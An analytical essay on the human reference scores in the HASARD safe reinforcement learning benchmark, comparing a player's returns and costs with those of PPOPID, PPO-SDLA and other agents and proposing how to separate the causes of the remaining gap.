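*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) records three human reference points for the same task, which shows how much the last column matters. The first is an estimate of the fewest actions needed by somebody who already understands the puzzle. The second adds up the fewest actions any first-time player needed on each level, even if different people set those minimums. The third, which is the official baseline, is the upper median of the first attempts. The difference between the first two is the number of extra actions needed to explore and work out the rules.

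*VISTA* (2026), which tests AI models on both benchmarks, gives the official scoring formula for a level of *ARC-AGI-3*. The formula divides the human number of actions by the agent's and squares the result, up to a maximum of 1.15. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25 per cent. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so people look better than they would if failures counted.

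A player's first attempt is the right comparison when a benchmark measures how quickly an agent learns. It would be a poor reference for deciding whether HASARD is solved, because agents there train for hundreds of millions of steps and the best safe score doesn't depend on how long it takes to learn. A better reference is the score of a player who has practised until they stop improving. Players also need a reason to keep practising, and a bonus for points gives them more reason than a flat fee to repeat a difficult jump 50 times.

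Screens and controls can favour either the human or the agent. The 2013 DQN agent saw small greyscale images and only every fourth frame. In Space Invaders, this made the blinking lasers invisible to it, so Mnih and colleagues showed it every third frame. HASARD's agents see 160-by-120-pixel images, and a person playing with a larger, sharper image may spot hazards that the agents can't.

HASARD also has two sets of controls. The full set has 864 button combinations and continuous mouse aiming, while the simplified set for Precipice Plunge has 54 combinations and no mouse. A person's score with the mouse is not a valid lower bound for the simplified version, because agents there can't aim that way. People also have a disadvantage, since the game advances 35 steps a second and a person who takes a quarter of a second to react is about nine steps late.

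### Current guidance

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a standard for comparing AI systems with people. They recommend testing a large sample of adults who are representative of the population and have at least an upper secondary education, and giving them the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. Researchers would then report the percentage of people the system outperforms and the uncertainty in that figure.

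Burnell and colleagues also consider requiring a system to match the best person in the sample. They regard this as a somewhat stronger test, but warn that the uncertainty of a maximum score is hard to quantify. They add that even a very representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, says developers should state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the test conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences from the AI's test. If they summarise the human and AI results differently, for example by comparing a human median with an AI average, they should justify the choice. Developers with no human baseline should explain why one would be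 inappropriate or infeasible.

The rules on equal conditions and disclosure carry over well to safe reinforcement learning, but the representative sample does not, at least for judging whether a task is solved. Most adults have little practice at Doom, so their average score would be a weak lower bound on the best safe score. A few practised players would give a tighter bound. A large sample is still the right choice for claiming that an agent plays more safely than most people.

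### What a budget adds

Atari players have one number to maximise, so it is enough to tell them to get as many points as possible. In a safe reinforcement learning task, a player also has to know the budget and what counts towards it. Otherwise, one person may avoid every hazard while another ignores them all, and their returns won't be comparable.

The player also needs some way to follow the cost. HASARD's status bar displays information such as health, armour and ammunition. In Precipice Plunge the cost comes from fall damage, which the player can see as lost health. In Collateral Damage it comes from harming neutral units, so the player's own health doesn't show how much of the budget is left.

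Adding a cost counter to the screen would help, but it would also give the person information that HASARD's agents lack, except for PPOSauté, which observes how much of its budget remains. The comparison could stay fair if people saw their total cost after each practice episode but not during the recorded ones, since PPOLag also gets cost information during training without having a counter in its observations.

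A player may misunderstand a budget that applies to the average over many episodes. Someone told to keep the cost below 5 will probably try to do so in every episode, and may stay well below 5 to be safe. This leaves some of the budget unused and makes the lower bound weaker than it needs to be.

Researchers can raise the lower bound by recording the same player in two styles of play and mixing them, like the routes in the delivery game. Suppose a player earns 30 at a cost of 1 when playing carefully and 50 at a cost of 11 when taking risks. With a budget of 5, a policy that takes risks in 40 per cent of episodes and plays carefully in the rest has an average cost of exactly 5 and an average return of 38. This raises the lower bound from 30 to 38 without asking the player to aim for an exact cost. The same calculation gives a lower bound for any budget between 1 and 11.

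The human-normalised score also needs care when there is a cost budget, because random play can earn a high return while exceeding the budget. In the delivery game with three routes, an agent that picks a route at random earns 7 on average, at an average cost of 8. A careful player who always takes the middle route also earns 7, at a cost of 4. Because the two returns are equal, the formula divides by zero, even though only the player kept to the budget of 5. Even where the formula works, it ignores cost, so it would reward an agent for taking the fast route every time. A comparison with a human player should therefore report the return and cost of each, and an agent should count as better than the player only if it earns more while staying within the budget.

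## The human comparison in HASARD

Tomilin and colleagues judged whether HASARD was already solved by recording a person playing every task at every level and comparing the scores with those of PPOPID, their best safe method. They concluded that PPOPID was comparable to the person only in Collateral Damage, which suggested that the other tasks were "still far from being solved". The scores support this conclusion for most tasks, but not for the easiest level of Precipice Plunge.

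### One player, ten episodes

For each task and level, the human reference is one player's average return and cost over ten episodes. Episodes last at most a minute, so the player needed no more than three hours of play to cover all 18 combinations of task and level. Each PPOPID figure is an average over five training runs of 500 million steps, and each run is equivalent to about 165 days of continuous play at the game's normal speed.

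The human player had the full Doom controls, including mouse aiming, sidestepping and an instant half-turn. PPOPID had the simplified controls, which lack all three. The simplified controls help the agent because the full controls are much harder to learn. PPOLag earned less reward with the full controls in all six Level 1 tasks, for example 14.03 instead of 29.09 in Collateral Damage and 40.84 instead of 147.24 in Precipice Plunge.

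The extra controls also make the human score a less certain lower bound, mainly in Armament Burden, where the simplified controls have no button for running. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag on this task with the full controls, they restricted its acceleration to keep the comparison fair, but they don't mention restricting the human player's. If the player could run, some of the human lead in this task came from speed.

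Tomilin and colleagues also don't report how much the player's scores varied between episodes, how long the player practised, whether the player knew the budget or could see the cost during play, or what size of image the player saw. The agent's image is shrunk to 128 by 72 pixels before it reaches the neural network. HASARD's project website calls the player an "expert Human" but gives no evidence of skill. In the public description of their software package, Tomilin and colleagues explain how to run a random agent and train new agents, but they don't mention recordings of human play or a script for running it.

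Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Position* that human baselines for foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) need more rigour and transparency. They also provide a reporting checklist. Their argument also applies to HASARD, where the missing details affect how readers should interpret the scores.

The player seems to have known the cost budgets and had some way of keeping track, because their average cost on Level 3 was 49.81 in Volcanic Venture, where the budget is 50, and 4.99 in Collateral Damage, where it is 5. But on Level 2 of Remedy Rush, the player's cost was only 1.22, about a quarter of the budget.

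The published numbers also don't look like averages of ten episodes. In Volcanic Venture, Remedy Rush and Collateral Damage, the published rules give reward and cost only in whole numbers, such as one point for each enemy killed. An average of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place, but 16 of the 18 human figures for these tasks have a nonzero second decimal, including a return of 42.33 and a cost of 4.11 on Level 1 of Collateral Damage. Either the number of episodes wasn't ten, or the recorded scores didn't follow the published rules exactly.

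### The scores

The table gives all of the published results, with PPOPID's return as a share of the player's in the last column.

| Task | Level | PPOPID return | PPOPID cost | Human return | Human cost | PPOPID ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 1 | 8.99 | 49.79 | 18.60 | 42.83 | 0.48 |
| | 2 | 5.50 | 50.30 | 16.85 | 31.50 | 0.33 |
| | 3 | 2.78 | 33.89 | 9.00 | 31.40 | 0.31 |
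| Volcanic Venture | 1 | 45.23 | 50.53 | 57.12 | 45.97 | 0.79 |
| | 2 | 33.52 | 50.38 | 42.91 | 45.09 | 0.78 |
| | 3 | 25.80 | 49.02 | 35.27 | 49.81 | 0.73 |
| Remedy Rush | 1 | 38.19 | 4.90 | 51.04 | 5.65 | 0.75 |
| | 2 | 32.92 | 5.15 | 34.72 | 1.22 | 0.95 |
| | 3 | 13.51 | 5.14 | 36.91 | 4.22 | 0.37 |
| Collateral Damage | 1 | 43.27 | 5.03 | 42.33 | 4.11 | 1.02 |
| | 2 | 27.23 | 5.12 | 17.34 | 3.10 | 1.57 |
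| | 3 | 14.51 | 4.97 | 16.40 | 4.99 | 0.88 |
| Precipice Plunge | 1 | 231.53 | 43.91 | 243.09 | 46.88 | 0.95 |
| | 2 | 162.16 | 50.77 | 226.11 | 44.35 | 0.72 |
| | 3 | 54.02 | 49.57 | 104.62 | 21.54 | 0.52 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 1 | 26.51 | 5.25 | 31.54 | 4.49 | 0.84 |
| | 2 | 20.84 | 4.92 | 34.66 | 3.09 | 0.60 |
| | 3 | 20.49 | 4.87 | 37.10 | 4.08 | 0.55 |

Unlike the Atari formula, this ratio doesn't subtract a random agent's score. That does little harm here, since an agent that stands still earns essentially nothing in any of the six tasks.

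The player earned more than PPOPID in 16 of the 18 cases and stayed within budget in 17. In every task, PPOPID earned a smaller share of the human return on Level 3 than on Level 1. On the harder levels, the player often found strategies that no agent learned. In Detonator's Dilemma, the player's return rose with each level, as the number of barrels increased from 10 to 15 to 20, while PPOPID's return fell.

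### Two references that disagree

PPO's return and the player's return give different answers about which Level 1 task has the most room for improvement.

| Level 1 task | PPOPID ÷ human | PPOPID ÷ PPO | Human ÷ PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 0.48 | 0.93 | 1.92 |
| Volcanic Venture | 0.79 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| Remedy Rush | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| Collateral Damage | 1.02 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Precipice Plunge | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
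| Detonator's Dilemma | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.06 |

Armament Burden is the task furthest from solved when the human player's score is the reference, and Collateral Damage is the only task where PPOPID matches the player. If PPO's score is the reference instead, Collateral Damage is the furthest from solved, and Armament Burden looks nearly solved because PPOPID reaches 93 per cent of PPO's score.

For Armament Burden, the human score is a better guide than PPO's to the best safe score. PPO's return of 9.68 was poor for any agent, constrained or not, because it spent much of its time overloaded and slow. The human player scored 18.60 at a cost of 42.83, within the budget of 50. If an agent can match the player using the agent's own controls, the best safe score is at least 18.60, and PPOPID had reached less than half of it.

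Neither reference score shows whether Collateral Damage is solved. PPO scored 78.61 by killing about 41 bystanders an episode, and a safe agent may be unable to score nearly as much. The human player's 42.33 shows only that the best safe score is at least that high, and PPOPID scored about the same, at 43.27. PPOPID might therefore be close to the best safe score or far below it.

The player also earned a higher return than PPO on four of the six Level 1 tasks, and stayed within budget on three of those four (Armament Burden, Volcanic Venture and Detonator's Dilemma). This adds to the evidence from constrained agents that PPO's return is not an upper limit. In Armament Burden, the player's return was almost double PPO's.

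Remedy Rush is weaker evidence. The player's return was only 0.26 higher than PPO's, a difference that could easily be chance, and the cost of 5.65 was over the budget of 5. Because the player exceeded the budget, the human score of 51.04 is not a valid lower bound on the best safe score, but it can be used to derive one. A player who repeated this performance in 88 of 100 episodes and stood still in the other 12 would average a cost of about 4.97 and a return of about 44.9. PPOPID's return of 38.19 is 85 per cent of that lower bound, compared with 75 per cent of the player's raw return.

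On the higher levels, the player beat PPO in only three of 12 cases, twice in Armament Burden and once in Volcanic Venture. The statement on HASARD's website that the human "currently surpasses all other methods" at Level 1 is also too strong, because four of the six methods earned more reward than the player in Collateral Damage. All four exceeded the budget, though PPOPID did so by only 0.03.

### How close PPOPID came

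Tomilin and colleagues don't define "human-comparable", so it is worth checking their conclusion level by level.

In Collateral Damage, PPOPID's return was slightly higher than the player's on Level 1 and 57 per cent higher on Level 2. Its cost was slightly over budget on both levels, so a strict rule would count neither result. But the excess is too small to explain the Level 2 lead. If the agent held its fire in three episodes out of 100, its average cost would fall to 4.97 and its return to 26.4, well above the player's 17.34. On Level 1 the two are about even, since the player left nearly a fifth of the budget unused. On Level 3 the player's return was higher, at 16.40 against PPOPID's 14.51, for almost the same cost. The conclusion about Collateral Damage is therefore sound for the first two levels but less so for the third.

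PPOPID also came within about 5 per cent of the player's return on Level 2 of Remedy Rush, but it collected more than four times as much poison. The player seems to have been unusually cautious on this level. On Level 3, which starts with half as many health vials and has more hazards and longer periods of darkness, the same player earned more, 36.91 at a cost of 4.22. The player could therefore probably have earned much more on Level 2 by using the full cost budget, so PPOPID's 95 per cent probably overstates its skill.

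The other close result was on Level 1 of Precipice Plunge, where PPOPID earned 95 per cent of the player's return at a similar cost. PPOCost earned 237.72, or 98 per cent, at a cost of 0.69, so an agent within budget was comparable to the human on this level. Tomilin and colleagues missed this partly because they compared the player only with PPOPID, their best method overall but not on every level.

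### The bottom of the cave

Unlike the other tasks, Precipice Plunge seems to have a built-in maximum return on Level 1. The agent earns 0.05 for each unit it descends in a cave, and very different ways of playing gave almost the same return.

| Level 1 of Precipice Plunge | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 243.42 | 475.62 |
| TRPO | 243.41 | 468.99 |
| Human | 243.09 | 46.88 |
| P3O | 242.53 | 176.41 |
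| PPOSauté | 241.37 | 424.35 |
| PPOCost | 237.72 | 0.69 |

A return of 243.42 corresponds to a descent of about 4,868 units. The costs provide an independent check on this depth. A fall of up to 96 units does no damage, and each further unit removes 0.1 health points, so one uninterrupted fall of 4,868 units would give a cost of about 477. PPO, which leaps straight down, had an average cost of 475.62. The close match suggests that PPO nearly always fell the full depth of the cave in a single jump.

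The published reward formula doesn't cap the score. It rewards every downward movement, so an agent that reached the bottom could in principle climb back up and earn more by descending again. Agents trained for 500 million steps would probably have found this easy source of reward if it existed, but none scored above 243.42, so either the episode ends at the bottom or the game rewards only depths the agent hasn't reached before.

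One published result seemed to contradict this. In the comparison of cost weights, PPOCost had a return of 609.65 at a weight of 0.1. The likeliest explanation is an error in how the training software restored the original reward. PPOCost trains on return minus the weighted cost, and Tomilin and colleagues report its return with the cost added back. At a weight of 0.1, training subtracts only a tenth of the cost, so adding back all of it inflates the return by 0.9 times the cost. Removing that excess gives:

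609.65 − 0.9 × 408.35 = 242.1

The same correction at a weight of 0.5 turns 441.61 into 242.0. Both corrected figures are close to the returns in the table. The correction also brings PPOCost's returns at a weight of 0.1 below PPO's in the other five tasks, so those results are no longer evidence that PPO missed half of the available reward.

A safe agent can also reach the bottom. Level 1 has a winding staircase, and each step drops 24 units, far too little to cause fall damage. The best safe score should therefore be about the same as the unconstrained optimum, roughly 243.4. This is the only HASARD level where the best safe score can be closely estimated from the published scores. When the benchmark came out, PPOPID had already reached 95 per cent of that score and PPOCost 98 per cent, so there was little room for improvement.

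The higher levels are different. On Level 3, the rows of pillars are 192 units apart on average, and a fall of that length takes off 9.6 health points. Five such falls nearly exhaust the budget, so a safe agent has to look for pillars that are closer together or wait for moving ones to line up. PPO ignored the budget and earned 487.17 at a cost of 894.22. PPOPID earned 11 per cent as much as PPO and 52 per cent as much as the human player. The human score is the more informative reference here because the player faced the same constraint as PPOPID, but it is a loose lower bound because the player used less than half of the budget.

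### An agent that beat the player

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared a new agent, PPO-SDLA, with the same human scores. PPO-SDLA is a Lagrangian method that recalculates the multiplier from each batch of episodes. It adds the average cost to a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return, and penalises cost once the sum exceeds the budget. If every episode has the same cost, the two averages are equal, so the penalty starts once that cost exceeds half the budget, whereas PPOLag's multiplier rises only when the average cost exceeds the whole budget.

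Of the seven methods that Yu and colleagues compared, only PPO-SDLA stayed within the cost budget in all 18 cases. Its return was higher than the human player's in six of them, and in four of those six its cost was also lower. The table shows its return as a share of the player's.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Volcanic Venture | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
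| Remedy Rush | 0.77 | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| Collateral Damage | 1.04 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
| Precipice Plunge | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The most striking change is on Level 1 of Armament Burden, the task that had looked furthest from solved when judged against the human score. PPO-SDLA scored 19.46 at a cost of 12.80, compared with 18.60 at 42.83 for the human player and 8.99 at 49.79 for PPOPID. If PPO-SDLA used the simplified controls, as the earlier agents did, then an agent can reach a human score without the player's extra buttons. The result also confirms that a safe agent can score about twice PPO's 9.68, the reference that had made the task look nearly solved.

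On Level 1 of Precipice Plunge, PPO-SDLA earned 243.30, within about 0.1 of the apparent maximum. That level is now solved even in the strict sense, provided the bottom of the cave really is the limit. PPO-SDLA beat the human player by only 0.21, but the small margin matters little because both scores are so close to the maximum.

The other leads depend on how well the player did. The 27 per cent lead on Level 2 of Remedy Rush is over a player who used only a quarter of the budget. The leads on Level 1 of Armament Burden and Levels 1 and 3 of Collateral Damage are all below 8 per cent and could be due to chance, because Yu and colleagues compare a few human episodes with averages from the end of training. Chance or unused budget is much less likely to explain the 79 per cent lead on Level 2 of Collateral Damage.

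The player remains ahead in 12 cases, including every level of Volcanic Venture and Detonator's Dilemma. On Level 3 of Armament Burden, PPO-SDLA earned 2.87 with a cost of only 2.85 out of a possible 50, while the player earned 9.00. PPO-SDLA barely improved on PPOPID's 2.78 there, although it more than doubled PPOPID's return on the first two levels.

Agents can still have room to improve on a task where they have outscored the human player. On Level 1 of Collateral Damage, PPO-SDLA earned 43.96 at a cost of 3.01, well under the budget of 5, while PPOCost earned 68.71 at a cost of 24.04. An agent that followed PPO-SDLA's policy in 91 of every 100 episodes and PPOCost's in the other nine would average a return of 46.2 and a cost of 4.90. The best safe score is therefore at least about 46, which is 9 per cent above the player's score and 5 per cent above PPO-SDLA's.

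## What the gap between agents and humans consists of

In 12 of HASARD's 18 combinations of task and level, the human player still has a higher return than every tested agent that kept within the budget. The player had different buttons, probably saw a sharper picture, and knew what night-vision goggles are for, so the gap does not necessarily show that agents are bad at trading reward against cost. Several experiments change one of these things at a time, so the gap can be partly broken down by cause.

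### Strategies the agents never found

On the harder levels, Tomilin and colleagues attribute much of the player's lead to strategies that none of their agents learned.

In Armament Burden, one button drops everything the agent is carrying, and a player can use it to discard very heavy weapons far from the delivery zone. This helps because of how the game restocks the map. An episode starts with ten weapons, and each delivered weapon comes back somewhere else as a random type. A weapon that the agent refuses to pick up stays where it is, so these weapons slowly fill the map. If the seven types are equally likely and an agent refuses the two heaviest, it can make about 25 deliveries on average, worth about 10 points in total, before only heavy weapons are left. Dropping heavy weapons would restart the supply if they also come back as random types. Level 3 adds decoys that weigh the agent down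 and earn nothing. The agent receives one reward for a whole load, so it can't easily tell which items earned it, and no method learned to avoid the decoys.

In Remedy Rush, the lights go out at intervals on Levels 2 and 3. Health items and poison disappear from view, but a pair of goggles stays visible and lets whoever picks it up see in the dark for the rest of the episode. No agent in the main experiments consistently fetched the goggles early. HASARD's project website describes the Level 3 agent as moving only while the lights are on. The goggles also turn the whole picture green, which hardly bothers a person but can impair a network trained on normal colours, so an agent that finds them by accident may play worse at first.

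On Level 3 of Detonator's Dilemma, a player can push a barrel away from the neutral creatures before shooting it. The agents mostly kept their distance from barrels instead.

In all of these cases the first step earns no reward, and it can also use up much of an agent's cost budget. Picking up an overweight weapon immediately adds to the cost. To reach the goggles, the agent has to cross a dark floor that starts with 80 hazardous items. A barrel explosion that takes all of the agent's 100 health points adds 4 to the cost, out of a budget of 5 for the whole episode.

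### Safety or exploration?

An agent may miss a strategy because it doesn't try it often enough to learn that it increases reward, which is a failure of exploration. Or the cost may keep the agent from learning a strategy it would otherwise have learned, which is a failure of safe learning. One way to distinguish the two is to check whether unconstrained PPO also misses the strategy, since it has the same network, image input and actions as the safe agents but its training ignores cost.

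PPO is among the six methods that Tomilin and colleagues describe as missing these strategies, so by their account the answer is yes. For Armament Burden, this is good evidence of an exploration failure. Dropping an excessive load restores the agent's speed, which raises return even for an agent that ignores cost. PPO had every reason to learn this and didn't. (Tomilin and colleagues add that their agents simply avoided heavy weapons, but that can't be true of PPO, whose cost of 109.30 on Level 1 shows that it was often overloaded.)

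The check is much less useful for the other two strategies, because PPO has little to gain from them. On Level 3 of Remedy Rush, PPO scored 53.16 while picking up about 68 hazardous items per episode, so it didn't have to tell health items from poison to reach that score. PPO also gets the same point for a barrel wherever it explodes, so it would probably leave barrels where they are even if it had explored every alternative.

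A better test for these strategies is to train a safe agent to use one in an easier setting, then see whether it still does in the harder setting. Tomilin and colleagues did this for the goggles in their experiment with training order.

### Easy levels first

Another PPOPID agent trained on Level 3 alone for the same 300 million steps as the agent that trained on all three levels in turn. The table compares the two and includes the main 500-million-step results and the player's scores, with costs in brackets.

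| Level 3 task | Level 3 only, 300 million | Easy to hard, 300 million | Level 3 only, 500 million | Player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush | 6.65 (3.89) | 18.82 (4.90) | 13.51 (5.14) | 36.91 (4.22) |
| Collateral Damage | 11.46 (5.29) | 15.32 (5.22) | 14.51 (4.97) | 16.40 (4.99) |

The easy-to-hard agent presumably learned to look for goggles on Level 2 of Remedy Rush, which has two pairs and shorter periods of darkness. It kept doing so on Level 3 under the same safety method and budget. The budget therefore allowed the strategy, and PPOPID could retain it once learned. The other agent lacked a way to discover it. Training from easy to hard closed 40 per cent of that agent's gap to the player, leaving 18 points that the goggles don't explain.

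Training on the easier levels first also helped in Collateral Damage, even though it has no hidden item to find. According to the project website, training directly on Level 3 makes the agent too conservative to take calculated risks. But that agent harmed slightly more bystanders and hit fewer enemies than the one that started on easier levels, which looks more like poor aim than caution.

The table also shows that 200 million more training steps on Level 3 doubled PPOPID's return in Remedy Rush and raised its return in Collateral Damage by about a quarter. Some of the published gap may therefore come from unfinished training, even at 500 million steps.

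### Changing the safety method, or removing it

Comparing PPO-SDLA, the agent from Yu and colleagues, with PPOLag and PPOPID comes closest to testing safe learning alone, because it differs from them mainly in how it sets the multiplier on cost. The next table shows how much PPO-SDLA narrowed the gap between PPOPID and the player. It omits Collateral Damage because PPOPID was already ahead of the player on two of that scenario's levels.

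| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | All | 77% | 1% |
| Volcanic Venture | None | 2% | 26% |
| Remedy Rush | 7% | All | 54% |
| Precipice Plunge | All | 16% | 81% |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 15% | 14% | 2% |

Where a new multiplier rule closes most of the gap, PPOPID's handling of cost probably caused much of it. The new rule closed almost none of the gap on Level 3 of Armament Burden, which has decoys, or Level 3 of Detonator's Dilemma, where pushing barrels helps, as one would expect if the obstacle there is finding a strategy. Other differences in set-up may also have affected the comparison, because Yu and colleagues took the older agents' scores from archived runs instead of retraining those agents.

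PPO, which ignores the safety constraint, earned only 0.69 more than PPOPID on Level 1 of Armament Burden, or 7 per cent of the gap between PPOPID and the player. In Volcanic Venture, the difference was 54 per cent of the gap. On Level 3 of Detonator's Dilemma, PPO earned 49.36 and the player 37.10, so an agent with the standard buttons and picture can clearly find and shoot enough barrels, but it struggles to do so without hurting anyone.

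Tomilin and colleagues write in the description of their software package that high rewards are easy to earn and that the hard part is earning them within the budget. This fits Detonator's Dilemma but not Armament Burden, where even PPO earned far less than the human player.

On Level 1 of Armament Burden, removing the constraint closed 7 per cent of the gap, while handling it differently closed all of it. This difference would make sense if the cost signal helps the agent learn that overloading is a bad idea, as PPOCost's results on Level 2 also suggested. Safe learning and ordinary learning can't be neatly separated in such a task, because information about cost is also information about how to earn reward.

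### What the agent sees

Doom's software has data on what each pixel shows and how far away it is. Tomilin and colleagues gave agents this information in two experiments to find out how much worse they perform when they have to infer it from the image.

One experiment on Level 2 of Armament Burden replaced the normal image with one in which each kind of object has a fixed colour. There were 14 colours, for seven types of weapon, four types of obstacle, walls, surfaces and the agent itself. PPOPID's return rose by 21 per cent at a similar cost. The same increase on its main result of 5.50 would be about 1.2 points, or a tenth of the gap to the human player's 16.85. Difficulty recognising objects therefore accounts for a fairly small part of the gap on this level.

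Adding each pixel's distance to the normal image raised the agent's return by 34 per cent on Level 2 of Precipice Plunge. The agent is PPO in the paper but PPOPID on the project website. PPO's return on this level was 324.69 in the main results, with a standard deviation between runs of only 0.06. This suggests that it was already jumping to the bottom of the cave, as on Level 1, and had nothing to gain from judging distances. PPOPID is therefore more likely. A 34 per cent rise would take its return from 162 to about 217, closing 86 per cent of the gap to the human player, provided that its cost stayed near the budget.

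If so, most of PPOPID's shortfall on that level came from poor visual perception, and a better safety algorithm might not have helped much. Some of the improvement may also have come from the fact that the distance data don't depend on light, since the cave gets darker towards the bottom.

### More buttons, lower scores

The full Doom controls have 864 button combinations and allow better play than the simplified sets, which have 6 to 54. To step left, for example, an agent with the simplified buttons has to turn left, walk forward and turn back. Extra buttons can't lower the best score that can be reached safely, but they did lower PPOLag's return on Level 1.

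| Level 1 task | Simplified: return (cost) | Full: return (cost) | Return kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 7.51 (52.41) | 4.97 (52.74) | 66% |
| Volcanic Venture | 42.40 (52.00) | 26.43 (49.58) | 62% |
| Remedy Rush | 36.37 (5.25) | 24.96 (9.26) | 69% |
| Collateral Damage | 29.09 (5.61) | 14.03 (4.85) | 48% |
| Precipice Plunge | 147.24 (44.96) | 40.84 (76.41) | 28% |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 21.49 (5.62) | 4.98 (4.42) | 23% |

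With the full controls, PPOLag's cost was almost double the budget in Remedy Rush and one and a half times the budget in Precipice Plunge, although Tomilin and colleagues write that it keeps to the budget. In both environments, the extra buttons made the agent less safe as well as less successful.

Good play didn't become any harder to carry out, so the whole fall in return is a learning problem. But it may not be specific to safe learning. Tomilin and colleagues ran this experiment only with PPOLag, and unconstrained PPO might lose just as much with 864 combinations to explore.

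The choice of controls also changes the size of the gap. On Level 1 of Precipice Plunge, PPOLag earned 61 per cent of the player's return with the simplified buttons and 17 per cent with the full controls. Giving the agent the simplified buttons and the player the full controls shows each at its best, but the comparison is then not like for like.

### What each side brings

A person who has played other games already expects lava to burn and barrels to explode. An agent starts with random network weights and has to learn this from reward and cost. Nobody tells the agent the rules either, whereas one sentence about decoys could be enough for a person to avoid them.

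No published HASARD experiment measures how much this knowledge affects return, but newer game-playing models make such a test possible because they take text as input. In *Player-1* (2026), the model receives a written instruction for each Doom map. One map resembles Remedy Rush, and its instruction includes "avoid poison bottles". Researchers could run a model like this on Level 3 of Remedy Rush with and without a sentence explaining the goggles. The difference in return would show how much of the player's return might come from knowing the rules.

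People also have an advantage in memory. When the lights go out, a player can remember where the health items were and walk to them in the dark. HASARD's agents have a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. But training adjusts this network over stretches of 32 steps, and each action lasts four frames, so a stretch covers less than four seconds of play. The network can retain information for longer, but training does little to teach it what to retain.

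The agent's great advantage is its practice of 500 million steps on a single level. Tomilin and colleagues also credit it with precise control in every frame, but in their experiments it chose an action only about nine times a second. This limits how finely it can aim or time a jump, whereas a person can adjust the mouse between those choices.

### Two readings of the gap

On one reading, the reasons for the gap don't matter. The player stayed within the budget and earned more reward, so better safe play exists and the agents haven't found it. Tomilin and colleagues use the human scores this way, and add that the player was probably not optimal either. The argument holds as long as the agent's actions and visual input allow the same play, and PPO-SDLA's results have since confirmed it on some levels.

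On the other reading, agents and humans differ in so many ways that the gap between them can't measure how good an agent is at safety. The experiments support this reading too, since an agent given distance data or an easier level to start on came much closer to the human player's score without any change to its safety method. A better safety method might also leave the gap unchanged if the agent still can't see where it is about to land.

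The gap between agents and the human player is good evidence that most HASARD levels were unsolved when the benchmark came out, but poor evidence about what was wrong with the agents. The two readings conflict only if someone uses the gap for both purposes. PPOPID earned 31 per cent of the player's return on Level 3 of Armament Burden, which doesn't mean that safe reinforcement learning is 31 per cent of the way to human ability.

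### How to separate the causes

A cleaner study would change one thing at a time on a single level, for people as well as agents.

| Compare | With | To measure |
|---|---|---|
| A player with the full controls | The same player with the agent's buttons, each held for four frames | Controls |
| A player with a normal screen | The same player with a 128-by-72-pixel image | Picture quality |
| Players who know the rules | Equally skilled players who don't | Instructions |
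| PPOPID with the normal image | PPOPID with object colours and distances | Perception |
| PPOPID trained from scratch | PPOPID that starts by copying recorded human play | Finding strategies |
| PPOPID | Another safe method, run with the same code and settings | Safe learning |

The score of a human player who used the same buttons and saw the same picture as the agent would also be a firmer lower bound on the best safe score for the simplified version of the task.

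The copying experiment would settle most of the argument about exploration, provided that the recorded players use the same buttons as the agent. Researchers would first train a network to imitate a player who drops heavy weapons or pushes barrels, then continue training it with PPOPID. If the agent keeps the strategy and gets more reward within the budget, its original problem was finding the strategy. If it stops dropping weapons, researchers should repeat the experiment with unconstrained PPO, because dropping weapons increases reward even without a budget. If PPO keeps the habit, that would suggest the safety method made PPOPID lose it. If the agent stops pushing barrels, a second safe method would be a better comparison, because unconstrained PPO has no reason to keep pushing them.

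It would also help to measure how often each agent drops its load, how soon it picks up the goggles and how far it moves barrels before shooting them. Tomilin and colleagues describe these habits only in words, so readers can't tell an agent that never tried a strategy from one that used it occasionally.

The separate effects may not add up to the whole gap. Finding the goggles and recognising items through their green tint each help an agent little without the other. Suppose better vision alone adds 2 points, copying a player alone adds 3, and the two together add 9. Four of those points come only from combining the changes, so the study would also have to test them together.

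## How many runs, episodes and players a verdict needs

Every comparison of this kind subtracts one average from another, and chance affects both. The agent may have been given easy layouts, its training may have gone unusually well, or the human player may be better than most. More episodes reduce the first error, more training runs the second, and more players the third, so a thousand episodes from one player still don't show how well other people play.

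### Episodes, seeds and players

HASARD's items and creatures start in random places, so a fixed policy earns a different return and cost in each episode. Training adds chance of its own, because two runs of the same method with different seeds produce different policies. If researchers train n runs and test each for m episodes, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is:

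standard error = √(s_run² ÷ n + s_ep² ÷ (n × m))

Here s_run is the standard deviation between runs and s_ep is the standard deviation between episodes of the same policy. If these are 4 and 10, five runs with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 1.84. Ten times as many episodes per run reduce it only to 1.79, while five more runs reduce it to 1.30. The same formula works for people, with players in place of runs.

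Tomilin and colleagues averaged each HASARD agent's results over five seeds and the last ten data points of training. The seeds give some information about how much results vary by chance between training runs. Averaging the ten data points smooths out noise within a run but doesn't add runs. The human reference comes from one person playing ten episodes, so it gives some information about chance variation between episodes but none about differences between people.

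The number of runs, episodes and players needed depends on the claim. To show that the best safe score is at least 40, researchers need only one safe policy that earns 40, tested on enough episodes. Failed runs don't weaken that result. To show that one method is better than another, they need many runs with different seeds, and to show that agents play as well as people, they need many human players.

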